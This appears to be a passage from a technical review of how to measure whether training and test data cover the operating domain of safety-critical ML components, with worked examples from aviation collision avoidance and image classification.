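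These results do not directly refute the fourth premise, because the training images were not pixelated in this way, and an engineer who had listed image quality as a factor would have recorded a gap. The results do show why an incomplete list is dangerous. Behaviour that the training data do not determine is left to chance, so two models trained on the same dataset can behave differently. A direct test of the premise needs a group that was in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues came close to such a test with ten classifiers of skin conditions, whose accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.03$). But this is weak evidence, because they tested four skin types and described the result as exploratory.

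Later studies have found the same effect in other kinds of model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, again changing only the seed. They then trained each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model was 89% accurate on new questions that kept the two groups separate. On questions that mixed the groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and the models that failed had done as well as the others on the unmixed questions.

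In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six random seeds. The word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection and by 8.57 points on another collection. The best run on the first collection was the worst on the second. They also measured how unequally the system served different groups of speakers. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar clean speech made this inequality vary more between runs. A larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the variation on most measures without removing it.

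Balancing the training set, as Burton proposes, therefore helps when the added examples rule out unwanted solutions. More data of the same kind may not rule them out. Developers also need to train several models both before and after changing the data, because one model from each stage may differ by chance. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

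### Training coverage and test coverage

Because models trained on the same data can behave differently, coverage of the training data and coverage of the test data support different claims. Training coverage describes what the component could have learned, while test coverage describes where developers examined the finished component. SMIRK's images of children, for example, count only towards test coverage. If a region has training data but no test data, developers have only an expectation about how the component behaves there.

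Test coverage can require many images. Suppose that developers want 99.99% confidence that a detector misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians in a region, the same figures that Kläs and colleagues use for stop signs. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, they need 4,601 independent images, the smallest $n$ for which $(1-0.002)^n \le 0.0001$. For the 160 combinations in SMIRK's illustrative data requirement, they need about 736,000 images. With SMIRK's actual limit of 7%, they need 127 images per combination, or 20,320 in total. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so developers would need more frames.

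### Coverage and the properties it resembles

Three small datasets show how coverage differs from other desirable properties. Each has 80 images, described by lighting and weather. In every combination of lighting and weather that occurs in a dataset, half of the images show a pedestrian. The first row gives the mix of conditions that developers expect in use.

| | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain |
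|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in use | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Dataset A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Dataset B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dataset C | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A and B differ in coverage. A reaches two of the four combinations, or 50%, and B reaches all four, which also makes it complete. On the other properties the two datasets agree:

- *Size* is 80 images in both.
- *Balance* is equal, because pedestrians are as common in one kind of lighting or weather as in another.
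- *Diversity*, in the sense of how evenly the images are spread over the values of each factor, is equal too. Both datasets are half day and half night, and half dry and half rain.
- *Representativeness* is equally poor, since each dataset is ten images away from the expected number in every column.

B and C have the same coverage, but only C is representative. Statistical tests can compare a dataset's proportions with those in use.

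Size is the property people most easily mistake for coverage. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, points out that 100,000 images from one afternoon at one location may cover far less than 5,000 images collected deliberately under varied conditions.

The terms are not standard. DataEval uses "completeness" for how fully a dataset uses the dimensions of a network's internal representation, while *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses it for coverage of the operating domain. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), engineers establish representativeness before checking the required combinations, on the grounds that adding data to fix the proportions would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. That is true if each combination must make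 up a required share of the dataset. If each combination needs a fixed number of examples instead, adding data cannot invalidate the check, but filling an empty combination can upset the proportions, so engineers would have to check representativeness again at the end.

### Four cases for testing a measure

Suppose that a training set has varied, correctly labelled examples of every region that matters. Four changes to it make useful tests of any proposed coverage measure:

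| Case | The dataset after the change | What the measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Developers have added nine copies of every image, each with a tiny change in brightness. | Stay almost the same |
| Hidden factor | No image shows fog, which occurs in use, and nobody has listed fog as a factor. | Fall |
| Wrong labels | The labels on all images of men in dark clothes record an empty road. | Treat these images as a gap |
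| Rare danger | No image shows a child running into the road, which happens in one input in 10,000. | Fall sharply |

A simple kind of measure fails in each case. Near-duplicates inflate a count of images. A calculation based only on listed factors gives the same result with or without fog, and one based only on the images is unaffected by their labels. If a measure weights each condition by its frequency, leaving out the running child lowers the result by 0.01 percentage points. No single measure may be able to pass all four tests, but engineers should know which ones their measure fails so that they can look for other evidence.

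### What a useful measure needs

Anyone reporting a coverage figure must state the target, the rule for when an example counts as reaching it, and whether the figure describes training or test data. Dataset A covers 100% of the individual lighting and weather values but 50% of their combinations, so "100% coverage" would be true but misleading without a stated target.

It also needs to justify its resolution, which is how finely it divides the domain. Large regions may contain inputs that the component treats very differently, but using smaller regions leaves more of them to fill and test. Developers can check a division by splitting some regions further and testing the component on each part. If the error rates differ substantially between the parts, the original regions were too coarse.

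Dangerous gaps in coverage have to affect the result more than harmless ones. Under SMIRK's illustrative requirement, a dataset without children and a dataset that lacks only the man in business clothes each miss 20 of the 160 combinations and score 87.5%. Because a single percentage doesn't distinguish these gaps, developers should either weight regions by the harm that a failure would cause or report the gaps for each hazard separately.

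A coverage measure should have a demonstrated link to failures. Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that there was still no indication of how data-quality metrics help to find or reduce defects. Developers can test for a link by removing data from chosen regions, retraining several times and measuring the errors in those regions on independent images. Without such evidence, a rise in coverage from 80% to 90% describes the dataset but gives no reason to expect safer behaviour.

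Finally, developers should not be able to raise the score without improving the data. They could do so by copying images, by merging difficult regions with easy ones or, most simply, by leaving a factor off the list. If Sahu and Carlan had included fog among the weather labels, every pair containing it would have been empty and the score would have been lower for the same dataset. A team that has to reach 99% therefore has an incentive to leave fog out. One safeguard is to have people outside the team set the list of factors before data collection begins, and to require a recorded reason for every later deletion.

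## Coverage of every cell of a described domain

The most direct way to measure coverage is to divide the domain into cells and count how many contain data. Engineers define each cell by choosing one value or range for every factor. Cell coverage is the share of required cells that contain at least one record.

### Counting cells

Engineers first divide each factor's range into intervals, called bins. If $B_i$ is the set of bins for factor $i$, every combination of bins gives the full set of cells:

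$$\mathcal{B} = B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_n$$

They then remove the cells that cannot occur or have no bearing on safety. If $\mathcal{B}_{\text{req}}$ is the set that remains, the coverage is

$$r = \frac{\text{number of cells in } \mathcal{B}_{\text{req}} \text{ that hold data}}{\text{number of cells in } \mathcal{B}_{\text{req}}}$$

For the earlier dataset of dry days and rainy nights, $r$ is 50%. If engineers could show that it never rains by day where the system will work, $r$ would rise to 67% without any new images.

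In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace proposed an earlier version of this check, in which engineers divide the ODD into subspaces and confirm that each holds enough examples. The proposal did not specify how small the subspaces should be. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), points out that the proposal's case study combined only mission pattern and operating environment, and that EASA and Collins judged the result by looking at a plot. The paper replaces the visual check with the ratio $r$ and accepts a dataset only when $r$ is 100%.

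### From an operating domain to factors

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) describes where the factors come from in aviation. Engineers start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work and assign part of them to the subsystem that contains the learned component, then to the component itself. At each level they list parameters with their permitted ranges and, where it matters, how often the values occur. The parameters are usually environmental (such as air temperature or image brightness), operational (such as altitude or pitch) or related to system health (such as whether the component must work with a failed sensor).

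In one example, a learned component works during take-off, at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level, so the engineers limit the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the system has to handle lower take-offs. The altitude and speed ranges form a rectangle, but one corner is impossible because no airport is as high as 15,000 feet, so no aircraft can stand still on a runway there. A domain is often smaller than the full combination of its ranges, so engineers have to remove the impossible cells.

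Some relationships between factors, such as those involving weather, are too complicated to write down in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded data instead. They place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ around each recorded point, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance, and combine the functions:

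$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A condition $x$ belongs to the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. The developers decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use held-out records to set the threshold accordingly. If they have examples from outside the domain, they narrow the nearby bells until $\alpha$ is clearly below the threshold at those examples.

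Engineers can use a domain drawn around the recorded data to decide when a system should stop operating, but it is a poor target for measuring the coverage of the same dataset. The domain extends only a short way beyond the recorded points, so the score will be high almost regardless of what the data leave out. If nobody recorded fog, for example, fog lies outside the domain, and no empty cell shows that it is missing. The target for a coverage claim has to come from a source other than the data under review.

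### A collision-avoidance network

VerticalCAS is an open-source research system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) builds the system by computing a table that scores every possible advisory in about 36 million situations, then training neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table.

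Stefani and colleagues used VerticalCAS to try out their method. They divided its five variables into bins of equal width:

| Factor | Range | Bins | Bins after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft, $h$ | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, $\tau$ | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
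| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They collapsed the intruder's vertical rate into one bin because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. They did the same with the previous advisory because it keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. Together these two decisions removed 99.7% of the cells.

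Two physical constraints removed more. The first excludes intruders that are too far above or below to become a danger in the time left. If the intruder flies level, the vertical gap can close no faster than the own aircraft's maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near collision requires a gap of at most 100 feet at closest approach. The largest gap that can still lead to one, with $\tau$ in seconds, is therefore

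$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\big(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau\big)$$

With ten seconds left, this gives a limit of 633 feet, and the engineers can remove every cell with a larger gap. The limit reaches the full 1,500 feet at $\tau = (1500-100)/53.3 \approx 26$ seconds, so the constraint removes no cells with more time left than that.

The second constraint removes encounters in which the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing, because the aircraft are then moving apart. The two constraints leave 76,416 cells.

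The researchers then counted the cells that held data from their earlier simulations, a file of 1.97 million records. These records came from test scenarios, so the result describes test coverage. They filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), with an average of about 305 records per filled cell. The constraints had removed 69% of these filled cells as irrelevant, which left 2,001 filled cells among the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). Nobody had designed the scenarios for coverage, so a low score was likely. The list of 74,415 empty relevant cells is more useful than the score, since engineers can convert those cells into new scenarios.

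### Whether the removed cells matter

Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative and write that "no safety-relevant combination is discarded", but this is not true for the domain in their table, which includes climbing and descending intruders. Suppose an intruder is 500 feet above the own aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the own aircraft descends at 1,000. The gap closes at 2,000 feet per minute, so the two aircraft reach the same altitude in 15 seconds. The second constraint removes this cell because the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

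The altitude limit also depends on what the intruder can do. Stefani and colleagues note that engineers should add the two aircraft's maximum rates if both can manoeuvre, and the effect is large:

| Fastest possible closing rate | Limit at 10 s | Full range from |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 ft/min (intruder level) | 633 ft | 26 s |
| 6,400 ft/min (both at 3,200) | 1,167 ft | 13 s |
| 10,000 ft/min (both at 5,000) | 1,500 ft | 8 s |

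Developers could avoid this problem by restricting the ODD to intruders in level flight. Julian and Kochenderfer did something similar when they removed the intruder's vertical rate from their networks' inputs for a study of level-flying intruders. But real intruders climb and descend, and a more recent version from DLR, presented in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), includes the vertical rate as an input.

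Leaving out the previous advisory is harder to defend. VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which of them runs. A cell in the reduced space therefore counts as covered after a test of one network, even if the other eight have never run there. Restoring the nine values raises the number of cells from 76,416 to 687,744 and puts coverage between 0.29% and 2.62%, depending on how many of those values appear in the records for each reduced cell. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) explains that the previous advisory also stops the system from issuing conflicting advisories in succession.

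Consistency between advisories affects safety. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a pilot who responds up to three seconds late, near collisions became possible. For example, the system advises a descent when the intruder is just above, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the pilot's aircraft passes the intruder's altitude, the system may reverse its advice, and the pilot may again respond too late. In their analysis, a rule against repeated reversals removed the danger. Engineers who ignore the previous advisory cannot tell whether their data include such sequences.

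Even with a level intruder, aircraft that are moving apart can be in danger if the network gives the wrong advice. Suppose the own aircraft is 150 feet below the intruder and descending at 300 feet per minute, with ten seconds left. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft ends up roughly 50 to 70 feet above the intruder, at the accelerations that Julian and Kochenderfer assume. A test in this cell could reveal the error, but the second constraint does not require one. The altitude limit avoids this weakness because it allows for the fastest movement that any advisory could cause. But it assumes that the danger ends at closest approach, and two aircraft flying side by side can stay close for much longer.

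A smaller loss comes from the edges of the cells. Keeping a cell only if its centre satisfies the altitude limit gives exactly the published total of 76,416, while keeping every cell that contains any dangerous state gives 77,504. One of the missing cells covers gaps of 120 to 150 feet in the last second. It includes a gap of 140 feet with 0.9 seconds left, which can shrink to 92 feet. Developers can fix this by testing the most dangerous point of each cell instead of its centre.

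### How cell size changes the score

Coverage depends on the width of the bins as well as on the data. Doubling the width for altitude, own vertical rate and time would merge the 192,000 cells into groups of eight. Halving it would split each cell into eight. The same 1.97 million records would then give these results:

| Bin width | Cells | Filled cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 24,000 | 807 to 6,455 | 3.4% to 26.9% |
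| As published | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Halved | 1,536,000 | 6,455 to 51,640 | 0.4% to 3.4% |

The exact values depend on how closely the filled cells cluster. A team could raise its score as much as eightfold by widening the bins, without collecting any more data. If one cell spans the whole domain, a single record gives 100% coverage. As the cells shrink, the score for any finite dataset approaches zero.

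Stefani and colleagues chose altitude bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. This is a sensible physical scale, but the networks may not behave the same way throughout a bin. Near the altitude where the correct advisory changes from "climb" to "descend", a difference of one foot can change which advisory is correct. Splitting some of the cells would help reveal such boundaries.

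### What one record proves

A test record in a cell proves that the component ran at one point there, but not how it behaves in the rest of the cell. The record counts toward coverage even if the output was wrong. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call full coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They compare coverage with Jeffrey Voas's model of software testing, in which a test must meet three conditions to reveal a fault. Filling a cell meets only the first, which is that the test runs the faulty code. The fault must also corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must reach the output.

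A training record proves even less about behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes nine VerticalCAS networks, each trained on all 4,053,465 points of its input grid so that it would memorise the table. Coverage of the grid was 100% and every label was correct by definition, yet the networks gave the table's advisory at only 97.77% of the points on average. That leaves about 90,000 wrong answers per network, though some may be harmless. This contradicts the assumption that a component trained on every region will behave acceptably in all of them.

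The researchers corrected the errors by storing every point a network gets wrong in a separate lookup table, which the system checks first. The combined system is always right on the grid. It rounds any situation between grid points to the nearest point, so the guarantee does not extend to the exact values an aircraft encounters. The method also needs a known right answer for every point, which a pedestrian detector does not have.

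For small networks, engineers can check a whole cell instead of a point in it. Julian and Kochenderfer divided part of the VerticalCAS domain into 653,600 cells and used a verification program, Reluval, to find every advisory each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took about five and a half hours of processor time. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from one second to the next. They proved that no near collision could occur if the intruder flies level and the pilot responds immediately with the expected acceleration. This proof is much stronger evidence than a record in every cell, but these networks had only three inputs each, whereas a camera image supplies over a million.

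Of the four test cases for coverage measures, cell coverage fails the one with unlisted fog. It also fails the one with wrong labels, unless a cell needs a correctly labelled example to count as filled. It passes the one with near-duplicates, because nearly all of them fall into cells that already hold data. The missing images of a child running into the road leave an empty cell if someone listed the factors that describe that scene. One empty cell among 76,416 would lower the coverage percentage by only about 0.001 points, but the dataset would still fail a requirement of 100%.

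### Who chooses the factors

Developers usually draw up the first list of factors, and experts then review it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) followed this process for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. They started from a description of how pilots would use the system, then added conditions from aviation standards and sensor specifications. They note that anything left off the list is assumed not to affect the system, and that someone has to check this assumption.

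Even for a system with so few inputs, three groups of researchers arrived at different domains:

| Factor | Julian and Kochenderfer | Werner and colleagues | Stefani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±8,000 ft | ±10,000 ft | ±1,500 ft |
| Vertical rates | ±6,000 ft/min | ±5,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Time | 0 to 40 s | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Previous advisory | nine values | not listed | nine values, then collapsed |
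| Pilot's reaction time | studied separately | 0 s | not listed |

Some of the differences reflect different purposes, and Stefani and colleagues say their numbers are only for demonstration. But a dataset that fills every cell of the narrowest domain would leave most cells of the widest one empty.

An ontology, a diagram of the things in a domain and how they relate, can help find omissions. Werner and colleagues drew one for an encounter between two aircraft. It linked the own aircraft to a pilot and the pilot to a reaction time, which the earlier steps had not identified. They then fixed the reaction time at zero, following previous research. A dataset in which every pilot reacts instantly would therefore fully cover this factor, although Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis found that a three-second delay was enough to make near collisions possible.

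In hazard analysis, engineers start with a harmful event and work back to its possible causes, so a late response by the pilot should appear among the causes of a near collision. Kaakai and colleagues recommend analysing how a model's errors on each category of data could contribute to hazards. One of their categories, "novelty", consists of inputs that appear to lie within the domain only because a factor is missing. In the take-off example, a model that receives only speed and altitude may give the wrong response in warmer air than it was trained on, and a monitor that checks speed and altitude would not flag the input. Engineers may discover the missing factor only during testing or after the aircraft enters service.

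Field data can supply conditions that nobody thought of. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes 95 types of traffic conflict, from loss of traction to turning across another car's path, from a large study of ordinary drivers and checks which of them appear in an autonomous car's recordings. People label some ten-second scenes, a vision-language model learns from these and labels many more, and a smaller model learns to predict the labels from data that the car's software has already computed. This makes it practical to check large collections, but a wrong label can make a category with no examples appear covered. The list comes from human driving, so it may omit situations that are difficult only for a machine.

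### Keeping the number of cells manageable

Every added factor multiplies the number of cells. Ten factors with ten bins each give ten billion cells, far more than any team can fill with separate tests. Constraints reduce the total, but as VerticalCAS shows, each constraint needs its own safety argument.

Engineers can also use smaller cells in more critical regions. Stefani and colleagues recommend this but used equal bins in their demonstration. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller cells where the aircraft were close in altitude and larger ones elsewhere. This concentrates the work where errors are most dangerous, but only if engineers know in advance where that is, because an unexpected error in a large, supposedly safe cell is easy to miss.

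Another option is to merge related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, into one. Stefani and colleagues advise checking each merged factor by temporarily splitting it to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears. They did not merge any factors themselves, so their study provides no evidence of how well this works.

Splitting the domain into smaller ones, sometimes called micro-ODDs, reduces the number of cells to cover when some factors matter only in certain places. Suppose a domain has ten factors with five values each, or about 9.8 million cells. If one factor is the type of road, and only six of the others matter on any given type, five separate domains, one for each road type, need $5 \times 5^6 = 78{,}125$ cells in total. The reduction comes entirely from dropping three factors in each domain, so developers have to show that those factors are irrelevant there.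 They also have to test the transitions between domains, such as a car leaving a motorway for a village street.

Some teams may prefer to exclude very unlikely combinations, which Stefani and colleagues would allow only if the certification authority agrees. But likelihood is a poor guide to harm. A filter that removes everything rarer than one input in a thousand would also remove cases such as a child running into the road. Another compromise is to keep every factor but require all combinations of values only within each small group of factors. How often the data should fall in each cell is a separate question, which *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* addresses only after every bin of a factor holds at least one sample.

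## Coverage of combinations of factors

When a domain has too many cells to fill, engineers can instead require every combination of values within small groups of factors. A t-way combination is a choice of values for t factors at once. Night with rain is a 2-way combination, or pair, and a child at night in the rain is a 3-way combination. If $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all t-way combinations that can occur, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the dataset $D$, the t-way coverage is

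$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

### Counting combinations

A domain with ten factors of four values each has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ cells but only $45 \times 16 = 720$ pairs of values from different factors, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to assign their values. Each record has a value for every factor, so it covers 45 pairs.

| Size of group, $t$ | Combinations | Covered by one record | Fewest records that could cover all |
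|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 (cell coverage) | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last column is $4^t$, because each combination of values for the same t factors needs its own record. A set of records that includes every t-way combination is called a covering array, and it usually needs more records than this minimum.

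The saving comes from leaving most cells empty. With two kinds of lighting, two kinds of weather and two kinds of pedestrian, these four records cover all 12 pairs:

| Lighting | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| day | dry | adult |
| day | rain | child |
| night | dry | child |
| night | rain | adult |

Pair coverage is 100%, but cell coverage is 50%, and one of the empty cells is a child at night in the rain. That gap matters only if a component can work on every two of these conditions and still fail on all three together.

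### The evidence from software faults

In ordinary software, few failures depend on many conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two. The paper analyses 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compares them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of conditions would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

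*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations. If no failure depends on more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in effect exhaustive. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every 4-way combination, whereas testing every combination of all 20 inputs would take $10^{20}$. They add that each input must have a small set of discrete values and that the software must not depend on complex sequences of events. They also warn that nobody can know the right t for a new system in advance, so engineers have to rely on the failure history of similar systems.

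### Whether the rule transfers to learned components

A plausible explanation for the interaction rule in ordinary code is that each branch tests only a few conditions, and a faulty branch usually fails whenever those conditions hold. In a neural network, however, all the inputs can contribute to every output.

Some evidence suggests that learned components also depend mainly on small groups of factors. In *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of features that determined each prediction, using three kinds of classifier on three tabular datasets. For most predictions, a subset of the features was enough. But the study examined what determines a prediction, whereas the interaction rule is about what makes it wrong. A table with a few named columns is also much simpler than a camera image.

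In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured the accuracy of four image models and one text model on inputs with one or two alterations, such as changes to an image's brightness and contrast. They then trained a small model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four alterations. The predictions had an overall error below 7%, but the error reached about 11 percentage points when three alterations were all severe. Average accuracy under many conditions can therefore be largely predictable from pairs.

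Testing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when factors are combined. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions about images. It damaged the images in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, which made 400 joint conditions per question. One model correctly answered "black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made. Depending on the model, between 21% and 61% of the questions answered correctly in their original form and under each change alone failed under at least one joint condition.

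Wan and Wang then checked how many of these vulnerable questions a covering array would find. They treated the type and strength of each change as four factors and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair:

| Choice of 25 joint tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% to 46% |
| Covering all pairs | 51% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% to 68% |

Covering pairs was better than chance but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions, and a simple rule of thumb found more of them than pair coverage did. Although the study concerns tests rather than training data, it shows that the interaction rule is not safe to assume for a learned component, at least at $t = 2$.

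Sometimes the physics of a task already shows that pairs are too few. VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system from the previous section, has 55,296,000 cells but only 19,280 pairs. If the intruder is $h$ feet above the own aircraft, the vertical gap after $\tau$ seconds at steady speeds is

$$h + (v_{\text{intruder}} - v_{\text{own}})\,\tau$$

so the danger depends on four factors at once. A failure could also depend on the fifth factor, the previous advisory, and 5-way coverage of five factors is the same as cell coverage.

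### Comparing two datasets

To calculate t-way coverage, engineers need a list of every combination that can occur. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, removed this need by comparing one dataset with another. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is the share of the combinations in dataset $T$ that are missing from dataset $S$:

$$SDCC^t(T, S) = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}$$

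Despite its name, this metric measures the share of combinations in $T$ that are missing from $S$, so it is 0 when $S$ contains all of them and 1 when $S$ contains none. The order of the datasets matters. If the training data contain only dry days and rainy nights, while the test data contain all four pairs of lighting and weather, half of the test pairs are missing from the training data, but no training pairs are missing from the test data.

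Without a full list, the measure ignores anything absent from both datasets. The result can be a perfect 0 even if neither dataset contains fog.

### The rotated-digit experiment

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested whether set-difference coverage is related to errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They described every image by four factors:

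- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do
- the average brightness of the pixels, in four ranges
- the image's region on a map drawn by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. The researchers trained one on upright digits, reduced each image's list to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. Each image has four factors, and therefore six pairs of factor values. They called an image covered if all six pairs also occurred in the upright data, and uncovered otherwise.

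| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of training pairs missing from test | Share of test pairs missing from training | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 161 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 375 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1,683 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2,126 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
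| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 2,547 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 3,152 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

(The published counts of covered and uncovered images at 75 degrees add up to 10,090, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

Cody and colleagues' conclusion that coverage is correlated with error holds for only one direction of the measure. The share of training pairs missing from the test data rises steadily as accuracy falls. A safety engineer needs the opposite share, that of test pairs missing from the training data, which shows how much of the network's input was not covered in training. For the rotated images, that share stays between 0.05 and 0.10. It is 0.07 at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, although accuracy at those angles is 0.95, 0.27 and 0.20.

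The direction that tracks accuracy is also easy to misread, because it depends on the size of the test set. A test set of one upright digit would contain only six pairs, so nearly all the training pairs would be missing from it, even though the network would almost certainly classify the digit correctly. Cody and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same number of images at every angle of rotation.

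In a later study, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six tabular datasets to compare the share of training combinations missing from correctly classified test records with the share missing from misclassified ones. They measured training combinations missing from the test records, rather than the reverse, because that measure had shown the stronger correlation with error. However, an accurate classifier makes few errors, so the two groups differ in size. On a dataset of 3,810 grains of rice, for example, a classifier that was 92% accurate would have got about 700 test records right and 60 wrong. The 60 would contain fewer combinations even if the errors were random. Cody and Freeman describe no correction for this, and the difference they measured grew with accuracy, as it would from unequal group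 sizes alone.

In one comparison, the results did fit the measure that matters for safety, which is the share of combinations in the deployment data that are missing from the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a slide presentation with the same title as the digit study, describes models that recognise aircraft in images of California. A model trained on the south did worse in the north, but a model trained on the north had no such drop in the south. The southern data lacked 12% of the northern combinations, while the northern data lacked only 2% of the southern ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of regions.

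### What covered images show

Counting images instead of distinct pairs gives a more useful result for the digits. The share of uncovered images rises from 1.6% at 15 degrees to 31.5% at 90 degrees, and accuracy falls as it rises. A missing pair is also a useful warning at every angle, because the network classified uncovered images less accurately than covered ones. At 45 degrees, it classified 18% of uncovered images correctly, compared with 49% of covered ones.

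Finding no missing pairs is much less reassuring. The network's accuracy on covered images fell from 0.96 at 15 degrees to 0.21 at 90 degrees. Even at 45 degrees, about three quarters of its errors were on covered images, so collecting data for every missing pair would have addressed only the remaining quarter.

Using this check as a safety argument has two further problems. Two of the four factors, the digit and the loop, come from the correct label, so a monitor could not calculate them for a new image during operation. The result also depends on the autoencoder region. Without that factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation does not change the digit or the loop and barely affects brightness. They knew they would rotate the images and added a factor that would respond to rotation. Developers who do not know how conditions will change cannot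 count on having such a factor.

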